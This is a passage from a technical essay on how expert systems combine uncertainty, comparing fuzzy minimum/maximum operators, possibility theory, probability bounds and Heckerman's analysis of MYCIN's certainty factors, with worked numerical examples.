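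Fuzzy logicians replied that fuzzy logic does not assume the fourth condition. Dubois, Prade and Smets, in their reply to Elkan, rewrote the second statement as "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". This matches the first statement only if "B or not B" is always completely true. That requirement is the law of the excluded middle, which fails under the maximum whenever B is neither fully true nor fully false. Zadeh made the same point in his response.

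Elkan foresaw part of this objection. He pointed out that the collapse also occurs under intuitionistic logic, which rejects the excluded middle. It can be avoided, he added, by admitting only the equivalences that Zadeh's operators generate, but he thought these equivalences allowed too little reasoning to be useful. Dubois, Prade and Smets disagreed, and cited a proof method that R.C.T. Lee had adapted to fuzzy logic more than twenty years earlier.

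I think the fuzzy logicians were right about the mathematics. A published review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) calls the result "almost obvious", and *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) was still clarifying it with simpler proofs thirteen years after the magazine article.

However, that defence does not work for an expert system whose conditions are either true or false. An organism either grows in chains or does not, so all the classical equivalences hold, including the excluded middle. Elkan quotes a more general theorem by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, which covers any continuous operators on a finite set of such statements and also allows only the scores 0 and 1.

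In one version of the argument, a function f gives the score of every "and", and f never falls when an input rises. Let x be the lower of the scores of A and "not A", and y the higher. Since "A and A" is the same statement as A, f(x,x) = x. Raising one input from x to y gives f(x,y) ≥ x. But f(x,y) is the score of "A and not A", which is 0 because the statement is impossible. So x is 0 whichever t-norm is chosen, which means one of the two statements is completely ruled out.

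In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade (1994) distinguished degrees of truth from degrees of uncertainty. Degrees of truth for gradual statements may be truth-functional, but degrees of uncertainty about classical statements cannot be truth-functional for "and", "or" and "not" all at once. Dubois and Prade also examined an almost truth-functional calculus of uncertainty and found that it could express too little.

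Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, built a base logic in which the scores of "A and B" and "A or B" must have the same sum as the scores of A and B separately, as they do for probabilities and for minimum and maximum. Adding the excluded middle gives probability logic, while adding truth-functionality instead gives a fuzzy logic that matches Łukasiewicz's logic with infinitely many truth values. One cannot add both, so the builder of an expert system has to decide which matters more for the statements at hand.

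### Possibility theory

Possibility theory makes the strongest case for using minimum and maximum on uncertain claims. It grew out of fuzzy sets, but it applies to statements that are either true or false. One begins by giving every way the world might be a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing speaks against it. The possibility of a statement A, written Π(A), is the highest degree among the cases in which A is true. Its necessity, N(A), measures how far we can be certain of A:

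N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose the laboratory's findings leave these four cases open for an organism:

| Case | Possibility |
|---|---|
| Round, grows in chains | 1 |
| Round, not in chains | 0.5 |
| Not round, grows in chains | 0.2 |
| Not round, not in chains | 0.4 |

The possibility of "not round" is 0.4, so the necessity of "round" is 0.6. The possibility of "not in chains" is 0.5, so the necessity of "in chains" is 0.5. "Round and in chains" is false if either part is false, so the possibility that it is false is the larger of 0.4 and 0.5. Its necessity is therefore 0.5, which is the minimum of 0.6 and 0.5.

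"A or B" is true whenever A or B is true, so its highest degree is the higher of the highest degrees of A and B. The maximum is therefore exact for the possibility of "A or B". "A and B" is false whenever A or B is false, so applying the same reasoning with the definition of N shows that the minimum is exact for the necessity of "A and B". Both results hold regardless of how A and B are related.

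The other two combinations have only bounds:

Π(A and B) ≤ the lower of Π(A) and Π(B)

N(A or B) ≥ the higher of N(A) and N(B)

If we know nothing about A, then A and "not A" both have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. Taking the minimum would give "A and not A" a possibility of 1 when the correct value is 0, and taking the maximum would give "A or not A" a necessity of 0 when the correct value is 1. The theory escapes the collapse because neither measure is truth-functional for all the connectives.

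Dubois, Lang and Prade, in *Possibilistic logic*, attach to each formula a number that serves as a lower bound on its necessity or possibility. If the scores of a rule's conditions are lower bounds on necessity, their minimum is a valid lower bound for the "and" of the conditions, and their maximum is one for the "or". A rule-based system that combines scores this way may therefore understate the necessity of a combined condition, but it won't overstate it.

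Elkan thought the minimum was too low for "and". He defined a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and supposed that the evidence has a strength of 0.5 for "red inside" and 0.8 for "green outside". Since the two findings reinforce each other, he argued, the evidence for a watermelon should be stronger than 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that a probabilistic model would not allow this either, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. I agree with them. A green rind may well make red flesh more probable, but the score for "red inside" should include that effect before the two scores are combined.

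Possibility theory does not justify the rest of MYCIN's arithmetic. If two separate arguments support a hypothesis with necessities of 0.5 and 0.4, the theory gives the hypothesis a necessity of at least 0.5, whereas MYCIN's parallel combination gives 0.7. In a chain, a premise at 0.6 and a rule at 0.7 give a conclusion of at least 0.6, the lower of the two, whereas MYCIN multiplies them to get 0.42. A builder who uses possibility theory to justify the minimum would have to replace both formulas, and several weak findings could then no longer add up to a strong case.

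Builders of fuzzy expert systems went beyond Zadeh's three formulas. Elkan searched the abstracts of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of a deployed expert system that used fuzzy logic as its main method for reasoning under uncertainty. In reply, Zadeh cited CADIAG-2, a medical diagnosis program, among other examples. Dubois, Prade and Smets also cited it, and added that the systems on their list used much more sophisticated inference than the 1965 operators. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's claim that fuzzy logic suits only controllers, but he holds that its advocates have yet to explain why it is the right model of vagueness or uncertainty.

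### Does probability suffice?

Some critics wanted to do without fuzzy sets altogether. Peter Cheeseman, an artificial intelligence researcher, was the best known of them in the 1980s. De Silva and Attikiouzel cite him for the view that a program meant to reason as people do must have the basic equations of probability built into it. They support this view with Richard Cox's argument that any other way of drawing inferences from degrees between 0 and 1 leads to contradictions. Cox dealt with statements that are either true or false, so his argument is strong for the hidden glass but has little bearing on the half-full one.

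Zadeh held that fuzziness differs from randomness and that probability handles only randomness. As a test of conventional expert systems, he asked in his 1994 reply for the probability that Z is large when X is medium, given two rules: if X is small, it is very likely that Z is large, and if X is large, it is not likely that Z is large. An ordinary probabilistic program cannot use "small", "medium" or "very likely" until someone turns them into exact categories and numbers. Zadeh proposed fuzzy probabilities instead, but he admitted that the answers could be too unspecific to be informative and could require a lot of computation.

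A probabilist can answer that vague words also have probabilities. Gaines offers one such reading, in which a score is the share of a population that answers "yes". The man is tall to degree 0.6 because 60% of people would call him tall, and young to degree 0.8 because 80% would call him young. Anywhere from 40% to 60% could call him both. The minimum is correct only if everyone who calls him tall also calls him young, so on this reading it needs a justification even for vague terms.

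The two sides were closer on the question that matters for MYCIN. Zadeh did not propose the minimum as a rule for probabilities. He wrote that the probability attached to a combined rule cannot be computed from those of its parts without an assumption such as conditional independence, and he complained that such assumptions were hard to justify. Cheeseman's side would have agreed that assumptions were needed and would have made them openly.

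### How people combine grades of membership

*On the suitability of minimum and product operators for the intersection of fuzzy sets* (Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno, 1979) tested whether the minimum or the product better describes how people combine vague categories. Sixty students in Aachen rated twenty objects as metallic objects, as containers and as metallic containers. "Metallic container" is a single word in German, so the students never had to interpret an explicit "and". The researchers chose the two categories to be unrelated and equally important, and held the two sessions about three days apart so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

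These are five of the objects, with the ratings that Zimmermann reports:

| Object | Metallic object | Container | Metallic container | Minimum predicts | Product predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking tin | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Bathtub | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Fridge | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Wine barrel | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Press | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

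Across the twenty objects, the students' ratings exceeded the minimum's predictions by an average of 0.052 and the product's by 0.134. Both gaps were statistically significant, so the team rejected both operators but noted that the minimum came closer. Fifteen of the twenty ratings were above the minimum. Since the minimum is the largest t-norm, no other t-norm could have fitted those fifteen better.

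Zimmermann and Zysno suspected that people let a high grade on one quality make up for a low grade on another. They tested this on credit decisions, using a hierarchy of criteria that they had worked out with 18 credit clerks and 50 invented applications for a loan of 8,000 marks. The best predictor of the clerks' ratings was an operator that mixes the product's "and" with its "or":

score = (x × y)^(1 − γ) × (x + y − x × y)^γ

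Here γ runs from 0, for no compensation, to 1, for full compensation (the version they tested also weights the criteria). With γ at 0.5, grades of 0.6 and 0.8 combine to 0.66, which lies between the two. The good fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers estimated γ from the same data instead of measuring it separately. The clerks could also read each file in full, so their ratings show how people trade off known qualities, not how they judge whether two doubtful claims are both true.

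## What minimum and maximum assume about probabilities

Suppose the score on each condition is the probability that the condition is true. PROSPECTOR's scores were probabilities, and a MYCIN certainty factor is close to a probability when the prior is small. Under this assumption, we can compare the minimum of the scores for A and B with the probability of "A and B".

### The Fréchet bounds

A strip one unit long can represent all possible cases. Shading on the left-hand 0.8 of the strip marks the cases in which A is true, and a bar 0.7 long, laid on the strip, marks the cases in which B is true. A and B are both true where the bar covers the shading.

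Sliding the bar changes neither probability, but it does change the overlap. Pushed to the left end, the bar lies entirely on shading and the overlap is 0.7. It cannot be more, because the bar is only 0.7 long. Pushed to the right end, the bar covers the unshaded 0.2, and the other 0.5 has to lie on shading. The overlap can't be less than that, even if we cut the bar into pieces. The positions in between give every value from 0.5 to 0.7. Writing a for p(A) and b for p(B), the general result is:

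p(A and B) is at most the lower of a and b

p(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

For "or" we need the length that shading or bar covers. That is a + b minus the overlap, since adding the two lengths counts the overlap twice. A large overlap therefore makes a small "or":

p(A or B) is at least the higher of a and b

p(A or B) is at most a + b, or 1 if that is larger

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, although George Boole had already given limits for an "and" in 1854. The minimum is the upper bound for "and", so as a probability it can be too high but never too low. The maximum is the lower bound for "or", so it can be too low but never too high.

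The overlap equals the minimum only when the whole bar lies on shading, so that A is true whenever B is true. The less probable statement therefore has to imply the more probable one. The same position of the bar makes the "or" equal to the maximum, so both operators depend on the same assumption. If the two probabilities are equal, the assumption is stricter, because A and B have to be true in exactly the same cases.

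*The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory* (van der Gaag, 1988) quotes an earlier paper by Ben Wise and Max Henrion as saying that "the less probable event occurs whenever the more probable event occurs". This reverses the implication. An event that occurs whenever another does is at least as probable as the other, so the quoted statement can be true only if the two events are equally probable.

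### Three assumptions about dependence

Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, another reissue of a 1986 paper, compared methods by what they take for granted about how statements go together. They used three reference points, shown here with the values for a = 0.8 and b = 0.7:

| Assumption | "And" | "Or" | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
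| Maximum correlation | lower of a and b | higher of a and b | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Independence | a × b | a + b − a × b | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Minimum correlation | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is larger | 0.5 | 1 |

The formulas match the three common pairs of fuzzy operators, but each row now assumes a different correlation between A and B. If we learn that B is true, the probability of A rises from 0.8 to 1 under maximum correlation, stays at 0.8 under independence and falls to 0.71 under minimum correlation. Wise and Henrion put fuzzy set theory in the top row, and also MYCIN under some conditions on the priors.

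Bonissone and Decker (2013), in *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity*, illustrate the three rows with an example adapted from Zadeh. If 30% of the students at a college are engineers and 80% are male, then between 10% and 30% are male engineers. Assuming independence gives 24%, which Bonissone and Decker call a somewhat arbitrary estimate. The college would find the actual percentage by counting the male engineers rather than by choosing an operator.

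Two statements, A and B, divide the world into four cases: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. The four probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers fix them, and the scores of A and B supply two. If no one provides the third, the formula for "and" determines it, so any single formula assumes something about how A and B depend on each other. A program could instead carry forward the lower and upper bounds on the probability that both are true. With ten conditions, the scores supply only ten of the 1,023 numbers required.

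Wise and Henrion grant that assuming independence, like assuming correlation, adds information that nobody has given. They therefore use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the probabilities that add the least information to what is known. When we know only p(A) and p(B), this means treating A and B as independent. On this view the product is the most cautious guess, while the minimum requires a stronger assumption. Zadeh had criticised other methods for assuming away missing data, and Wise and Henrion reply that his own formulas amount to stronger assumptions than necessary.

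That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the minimum for uncertain facts because the minimum seems to need no assumptions. It does not apply to fuzzy sets used to describe vague terms.

The same gap opens when a rule passes its premise's score to its conclusion. If E is the premise and H the conclusion, then

p(H) = p(H|E) × p(E) + p(H|not E) × (1 − p(E))

A rule's strength gives p(H|E) but not p(H|not E). Wise and Henrion set p(H|not E) to 0 for maximum correlation and 1 for minimum correlation. For the streptococcus rule, with a strength of 0.7 and a premise probability of 0.6, the conclusion gets 0.42 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. For independence they use 0.5, which gives 0.62, but this is only a midpoint. If the conclusion were independent of the premise, p(H|not E) would equal p(H|E) and the rule would be useless. They admit that these choices are somewhat arbitrary. PROSPECTOR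 avoided the problem by having the expert supply p(H|not E).

### How the gap grows

Wise and Henrion note that the range of possible error widens as A and B become more uncertain. For both "and" and "or", the distance between the two bounds is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. It is 0.2 when a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, and reaches its largest value, 0.5, when both are 0.5. If either statement is certain, the distance is 0 and all three rows of the table agree.

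Long premises are more sensitive to the choice. The following table gives the score of an "and" whose conditions each have a probability of 0.9:

| Number of conditions | Maximum correlation | Independence | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |

Each condition is false on 0.1 of the strip. Under maximum correlation these ten stretches lie on top of one another, leaving 0.9 of the strip where all ten conditions hold. Under minimum correlation they lie end to end and cover the whole strip, so the ten conditions never all hold at once. An "or" of ten statements at 0.1 each scores one minus the corresponding "and", which gives 0.1 under maximum correlation, 0.65 under independence and 1 under minimum correlation.

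The minimum is 0.9 in every row because it doesn't depend on the number of conditions. Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, likewise criticizes MYCIN's "and" and "or" for ignoring all but one of N pieces of data.

With three or more statements, minimum correlation cannot always hold for every pair. For example, three statements at 0.5 cannot all exclude one another, because three bars of length 0.5 do not fit side by side on a strip of length 1. Maximum correlation can always hold for every pair, since we can lay all the bars from the left end. *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (2020) extends this result to three statements of the form "if H then E". It proves that, whatever the three probabilities are, it is coherent to give every "and" the minimum of the probabilities of the statements it joins, as long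 as the events involved have no logical connections. Coherent means that nobody could use the numbers to construct a set of bets that is sure to lose.

This consistency breaks down when rules include negations. If B lies wholly inside A, then "not B" overlaps A as little as possible, so maximum correlation between A and B means minimum correlation between A and "not B". With A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, the minimum gives 0.7 for "A and B" and 0.3 for "A and not B". Exactly one of the two holds whenever A does, so their scores should add up to 0.8, but they add up to 1. MYCIN could run into this problem because some of its conditions tested whether a value was false.

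### Adams's objection

In 1976, Adams argued against the two operators with a single extreme example, a pair of hypotheses that cannot both be true. Their "and" is always false, yet the minimum can give it a substantial score. Their "or" should be more probable than either hypothesis alone, but the maximum gives it the same score as the higher-scoring one.

Suppose a single organism is *E. coli* with probability 0.5 and *Klebsiella* with probability 0.4. The minimum gives 0.4 for "both" when the correct value is 0, and the maximum gives 0.5 for "one or the other" when the correct value is 0.9. Assuming independence gives 0.2 and 0.7, which are also wrong. Only the operators that assume minimum correlation give both correct values. Minimum and maximum can therefore be the best operators for two findings from the same test but the worst for two rival diagnoses.

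MYCIN had many sets of mutually exclusive alternatives, such as the possible sites of a culture. It implicitly took the maximum over a list of sites, but the correct score would have been the sum, since any one culture comes from only one site. The error probably did little harm, because a physician would normally know where a culture came from.

Adams did not think these two operators mattered much to MYCIN, though he said the extent of their use was unclear. Van der Gaag disagreed, pointing out that MYCIN applies them to every rule whose premise has more than one condition, so they might considerably affect its final conclusions.

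MYCIN took a minimum almost every time it tried a rule, but the choice of operator affects the result only when at least two conditions in the same premise are uncertain. If two conditions are certain and the third has a value of 0.6, every row of Wise and Henrion's table gives 0.6.

Some evidence suggests that MYCIN's premises were mostly of this harmless sort. Adams accepted that the program performed well despite his theoretical objections, and suggested that its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. The MYCIN team later examined the program's reasoning networks and reported in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the chains were indeed short and that premises often passed a score of 1.0 to the conclusion, which means that every condition was certain. The team was explaining why the exact strengths of the rules mattered little, but the finding applies equally to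 the minimum. It does not carry over to fields where most observations are doubtful, and Adams warned that the model could not be expected to succeed as well in many of them.

### When the minimum is a reasonable choice

When one condition implies the other, as "the patient has a fever above 39 degrees" implies "the patient has a fever", the minimum is the exact probability that both hold. But then the weaker condition is redundant. People usually add a second condition to a rule because it could fail when the first one holds, and in those cases the minimum is too high.

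The minimum is easier to justify when two different findings share one source of doubt. Suppose a laboratory reports that an organism is gram-positive and round, but there is a 0.1 chance that someone swapped the sample, in which case neither finding is true of this patient's organism. If the sample is the right one, each finding is correct with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent. Overall, each finding has a probability of 0.88, and both are true with probability 0.86. The minimum gives 0.88 and the product 0.78. The minimum is closer because both findings depend mainly on whether the laboratory tested the right sample.

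Findings that merely point to the same disease are less closely tied. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 17% had a fever, 14% had a rash and 4.9% had both. The minimum gives 14% and the product gives 2.4%. The true figure is between them, as it is whenever two findings tend to occur together without one implying the other, and in this example it is much nearer to the product. The MYCIN team advised keeping dependent findings in a single premise, which would have moved the true values towards the minimum, but we can't tell how far without data on the pairs.

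The minimum is also an upper bound on the probability of an "and", however its conditions are related. If the least probable condition in a premise has a probability of 0.2 or less, so does the premise. If MYCIN's numbers are read as probabilities, its threshold therefore never blocked an "and" with a probability above 0.2, although it could pass one that was impossible. The maximum can cause the opposite error, blocking an "or" that should pass. Two alternatives at 0.2 each have a maximum of 0.2 and fail the test, but if they exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is 0.4.

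These guarantees hold only for probabilities. Certainty factors are meant to measure changes in belief, and van der Gaag showed that the minimum can be wrong for them even when one condition implies the other.

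## Why the operators conflict with conditional independence

MYCIN's arithmetic conflicts with the 1975 definition of a certainty factor even when no "and" or "or" is involved. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.4, one finding supports it with a CF of 0.7, and another opposes it with a CF of −0.5. Under the definition, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41 if the supporting finding comes first, but falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76 if the opposing finding comes first. MYCIN's parallel function gives the same result in either order.

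The two results differ because the example keeps both CFs fixed, whereas under the 1975 definition a finding's CF usually changes once another finding is known, as the rash's did after the fever. Heckerman overstated the problem when he took the difference to mean that the definition makes belief depend on the order of the evidence. The probability of a hypothesis given two findings is the same whichever one the physician heard about first, whatever scale we use to report the change. Because a finding's CF can change with the other evidence, the definition and modularity cannot both be kept. Heckerman kept modularity, which MYCIN's builders relied on, and dropped the definition.

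### MYCIN's requirements as axioms

In its place he put the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to have, and asked which quantities have them all:

- A CF lies between −1 and 1, and CFs can be ranked from lowest to highest.
- A piece of evidence has the same CF for a hypothesis whatever else is known (modularity).
- The order and grouping of the evidence make no difference to the combined CF.
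- If one piece of evidence has a higher CF than another, it still does after each is combined with the same third piece.
- Evidence with a CF of 0 changes nothing.
- Two CFs of equal size and opposite sign cancel.
- A CF of 1 means proof and −1 means disproof, and weaker evidence cannot undo either.

Shortliffe and Buchanan never stated modularity as a requirement, but they implied it by writing the CF as a function of only the hypothesis and the evidence, with no argument for what was already known. The cancelling property followed from their parallel function, and Heckerman made it an axiom.

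He also required the CF to be a smooth function of the prior and posterior probabilities, and to increase with the posterior for a given prior.

### From the axioms to the likelihood ratio

Under the axioms, every certainty factor (CF) can be rescaled into a weight so that combining two pieces of evidence means adding their weights. Petr Hájek had already noticed this additive structure. A CF of 0 becomes a weight of 0, and CFs of 1 and −1 become infinite weights.

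Suppose one finding changes the probability of H from x to y, and a second changes it from y to z. The weight of the change from x to z must equal the sum of the weights of the two steps. This holds for every x, y and z only if each weight equals F(posterior) − F(prior) for some function F.

We still need to find F. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of H by its likelihood ratio, L. If pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given H and given not H, L is the same whatever else is known. The weight has to be the same too, so F must turn multiplying the odds by a fixed factor into adding a fixed amount. The logarithm of the odds is the only smooth function that does this, apart from a constant multiplier. The weight is then the logarithm of L, and the CF is an increasing function of L.

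This step assumes conditional independence, which Heckerman acknowledges the axioms don't quite require. Another F is possible, but then all the evidence for a hypothesis would have to be dependent in one uniform way, fixed by the choice of F. He found that much less attractive, so he added conditional independence as a further requirement. The requirement rests on his judgment rather than a proof, but it is hard to think of a field in which every pair of findings would follow the same formula.

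The rescaling back from weights to CFs is still open, apart from having to treat support and opposition symmetrically, so infinitely many definitions satisfy the axioms. One of them reproduces MYCIN's parallel function exactly. Heckerman gives it in his later overview:

CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is less than 1

To check the case of two supporting rules with CFs X and Y, turn the first line around to get L = 1 / (1 − X) for one rule and 1 / (1 − Y) for the other. Multiplying them gives 1 / ((1 − X)(1 − Y)), and converting back gives:

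CF = 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y) = X + Y × (1 − X)

This is MYCIN's function. For a supporting rule X and an opposing rule Y, the product is (1 + Y) / (1 − X). Converting that back gives (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), which is van Melle's revision. Van Melle made the revision for practical reasons, but it is equivalent to Bayes' theorem for conditionally independent evidence.

In the example of 1,000 people, fever has a likelihood ratio of 8 and rash one of 5, so their CFs are now 0.875 and 0.8. The rash's CF is 0.8 whether or not we already know about the fever. The two CFs combine to 0.975, which matches the joint likelihood ratio of 40.

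The new definition equals the old measure of belief divided by the posterior, so the two can differ widely when the hypothesis is rare. Under the old definition, a rule with a CF of 0.7 raises the probability of an organism with a prior of 0.05 to 0.72. Under the new one, a CF of 0.7 is a likelihood ratio of 3.3, which raises the probability to only 0.15. According to Heckerman, the experts who supplied MYCIN's numbers had roughly the posterior probability in mind. The new definition therefore explains the program's arithmetic but does not fit the numbers the experts supplied.

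He proposed asking experts a more precise question. They could estimate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Or they could assume the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and estimate its probability given the evidence. An answer of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and, since the starting odds were even, a likelihood ratio of 9.

### What modularity requires of the evidence

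Conditional independence makes the CF of a finding the same in every context. To prove the converse, let a and b be the probabilities of a rash among the sick and the well (0.5 and 0.1 in the example), and let a′ and b′ be the corresponding probabilities among people known to have a fever.

Modularity requires the likelihood ratio of a rash to stay at 5, so a′ must be five times b′. The pair 0.25 and 0.05 would meet this condition while making fever and rash dependent. But the absence of a rash is evidence too, and its likelihood ratio, (1 − a) / (1 − b), must also stay at 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. With 0.25 and 0.05, it would become 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.79. Only 0.5 and 0.1 preserve both ratios, so a fever must leave the probability of a rash unchanged in both groups. The same argument works for any finding that bears on the hypothesis. Modularity therefore requires independence both given the hypothesis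 and given its negation.

MYCIN ignored a premise that was probably false, which amounts to giving the absence of a finding a CF of 0. But if fever makes a disease more probable, the absence of fever must make it less probable, because the prior is a weighted average of the two posteriors. In the example, only 20 of the 830 people without a fever (2.4%) are sick. Heckerman concluded that MYCIN's sequential function, unlike its parallel function, could have no probabilistic interpretation.

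### A premise with two uncertain conditions

Heckerman wrote that it was "not very difficult to show" that the fuzzy operators violate conditional independence, but he gave no proof. A small example is enough to prove it.

Let A and B be two unrelated statements, each with a prior of 0.5. For example, A could be that an organism is round, and B that it grows in chains. A laboratory tests each statement and reports a positive result with probability 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. A positive report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a CF of 8/9, or about 0.89. The errors in the two reports are independent.

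Two positive reports arrive. These are the four possible cases:

| Case | Prior | Probability of two positive reports |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Only A true | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Only B true | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Neither true | 0.25 | 0.01 |

If "A and B" is true, the probability of two positive reports is 0.81. If it is false, the probability is the average over the other three cases, 0.063. The likelihood ratio for "A and B" is therefore 0.81 / 0.063 = 12.8, which corresponds to a CF of 0.92. The same method gives the other exact values below. The last column shows the result of treating the two reports as modular evidence for the whole premise, which means calculating the effect of each report alone and then combining the effects with MYCIN's parallel function.

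| Premise | Positive reports | Exact ratio | Exact CF | Minimum or maximum | Separate updates combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | 12.8 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| A and B | One | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| A or B | Both | 33 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| A or B | One | 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The minimum is close to the exact value when there are reports on both A and B, but far from it when there is a report on only one. A report on A alone raises the probability of "A and B" from 0.25 to 0.45, but B still has a CF of 0, so the minimum is 0 and MYCIN would have skipped the rule.

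The minimum and maximum also break the axioms directly, without reference to probabilities. Under the minimum, a report on A alone gives "A and B" a CF of 0, and so does a report on B alone. Evidence with a CF of 0 changes nothing, so the two reports together should also leave the premise at 0, but the minimum gives 0.89. Under the maximum, each report alone gives "A or B" a CF of 0.89. Two modular pieces of evidence of that strength should combine to 0.99, but the maximum gives 0.89.

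Modularity also fails with the exact values. For "A and B", each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.45, so two conditionally independent reports of that strength would have a joint ratio of 6.0. The true ratio is 12.8. A better operator than the minimum could bring the premise's score closer to its true value, but it could not make the two reports conditionally independent evidence for "A and B".

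PROSPECTOR's version, which takes the minimum of the probabilities, does no better here. It gives "A and B" a prior of 0.5, when the correct value is 0.25. After one report, the minimum of 0.9 and 0.5 is still 0.5, so the report has no effect. After both reports it gives 0.9, when the correct value is 0.81.

### Why the two reports become dependent

If "A and B" is true, both statements are true, and each report is positive with probability 0.9 whatever the other one is, so the reports are independent. If "A and B" is false, each report is positive with probability 0.37, but a positive report on A lowers the probability of a positive report on B to 0.17. This happens because at least one of the statements must be false, and if A is probably true, B is probably the false one. Two positive reports are therefore much less likely under a false premise than independence would suggest, which makes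 them stronger evidence for it being true.

For "A or B", by contrast, the reports are dependent when the statement is true. If "A or B" is false, both A and B are false and the reports are independent. If it is true, each report is positive with probability 0.63, but once one is positive, the probability for the other is only 0.52, because the first report already accounts for the truth of "A or B". Two positive reports are therefore less probable than independence would suggest, so multiplying the separate likelihood ratios gives 40 when the correct figure is 33.

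In both cases the conflict arises because one group combines different situations. "Not (A and B)" covers three of the four cases, and two reports that are independent within each case need not be independent in the mixture. Likewise, fever and rash need not be independent in the whole population, which mixes the sick with the well. Van der Gaag notes that, for a MYCIN hypothesis H, two findings can be independent given H, given not H and in the whole population only if H was already certain or impossible, or one of the findings has no bearing on it.

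### The exact answer depends on the priors

Suppose we keep the same two reports, each with a CF of 0.89, and change only the prior p that A and B share. The likelihood ratio for "A and B" works out as follows:

with both reports: 81 × (1 + p) / (1 + 17p)

with one report: 9 × (1 + p) / (1 + 9p)

| Prior of A and of B | CF of "A and B", both reports | CF of "A and B", one report |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
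| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Close to 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The two conditions have the same CFs in every row, but the CF of the premise varies. So no function of those two CFs alone, including the minimum and the product, can give the correct premise CF in every row.

With both reports in, the minimum is the limiting value for conditions that were almost certain from the start. MYCIN's parallel function, which combines two CFs of 0.89 into 0.99, is the limiting value for conditions that were very improbable. When both are improbable, a false premise nearly always means that both conditions are false, so the reports stay almost independent. That is closer to MYCIN's usual situation, since most candidate organisms were improbable to begin with. This does not mean that the program should have used the parallel function for "and". With a report on only one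 of two rare conditions, that function would give 0.89. This is the correct change in belief, but with priors of 0.01 the probability of the premise would still be below 0.001. A rule whose second condition has no support at all should probably not fire there, and MYCIN's did not. To decide whether a rule should fire, the designers needed the probability of the premise, which a measure of change does not supply.

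### Three or more hypotheses

The same mixing of cases causes errors in MYCIN's parallel function even without any "and" or "or". Suppose an organism is X, Y or Z, each with probability 1/3, and two tests come back positive. Each test is positive with probability 0.9 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0.1 for Z, and the tests are independent given the organism. If the organism is not X, a positive result has probability 0.3, the average of 0.5 and 0.1, so each test has a likelihood ratio of 3 for X. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9, which corresponds to a CF of 0.89.

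The correct ratio is smaller. The probability of two positive results is 0.25 for Y and 0.01 for Z, which averages 0.13. For X it is 0.81, so the ratio is 6.2 and the CF is 0.84. The parallel function would give X a probability of 0.82, but the correct value is 0.76. The function overcounts the evidence because, if the organism is not X, a first positive test makes Y more probable than Z, which raises the probability of a second positive test.

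Heckerman's own argument is more abstract and reaches a stronger conclusion. Suppose that exactly one of H1, H2 and H3 is true, that one finding rules out H2, and that another rules out H1. If H3 is false, the first finding leaves only H1 and the second leaves only H2. If evidence is independent given "not H3", any further finding must be equally probable in both cases, so it cannot help to distinguish H1 from H2. He concluded that certainty factors cannot manage uncertainty in a network that contains three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses covering all the possibilities. MYCIN's central question, the identity of an organism, involves such a set of hypotheses.

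In his later overview, Heckerman notes that idiot Bayes, which certainty factors were supposed to improve on, does not assume that findings are independent given the negation of each hypothesis. His example is a program that identifies aircraft by their speed, fuselage size and heat plume. These clues could well be independent for each type of aircraft, but they cannot also be independent for "any type but this one", which mixes airliners with fighters. Citing a 1986 paper by Johnson, he calls the parallel function's assumptions "essentially impossible to satisfy" when there are more than two hypotheses.

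### Evidence that arrives by two routes

Heckerman adds that the network of rules must be a tree, in which each piece of evidence reaches a hypothesis by only one route. If evidence can reach the hypothesis by several routes, the parallel function counts it several times.

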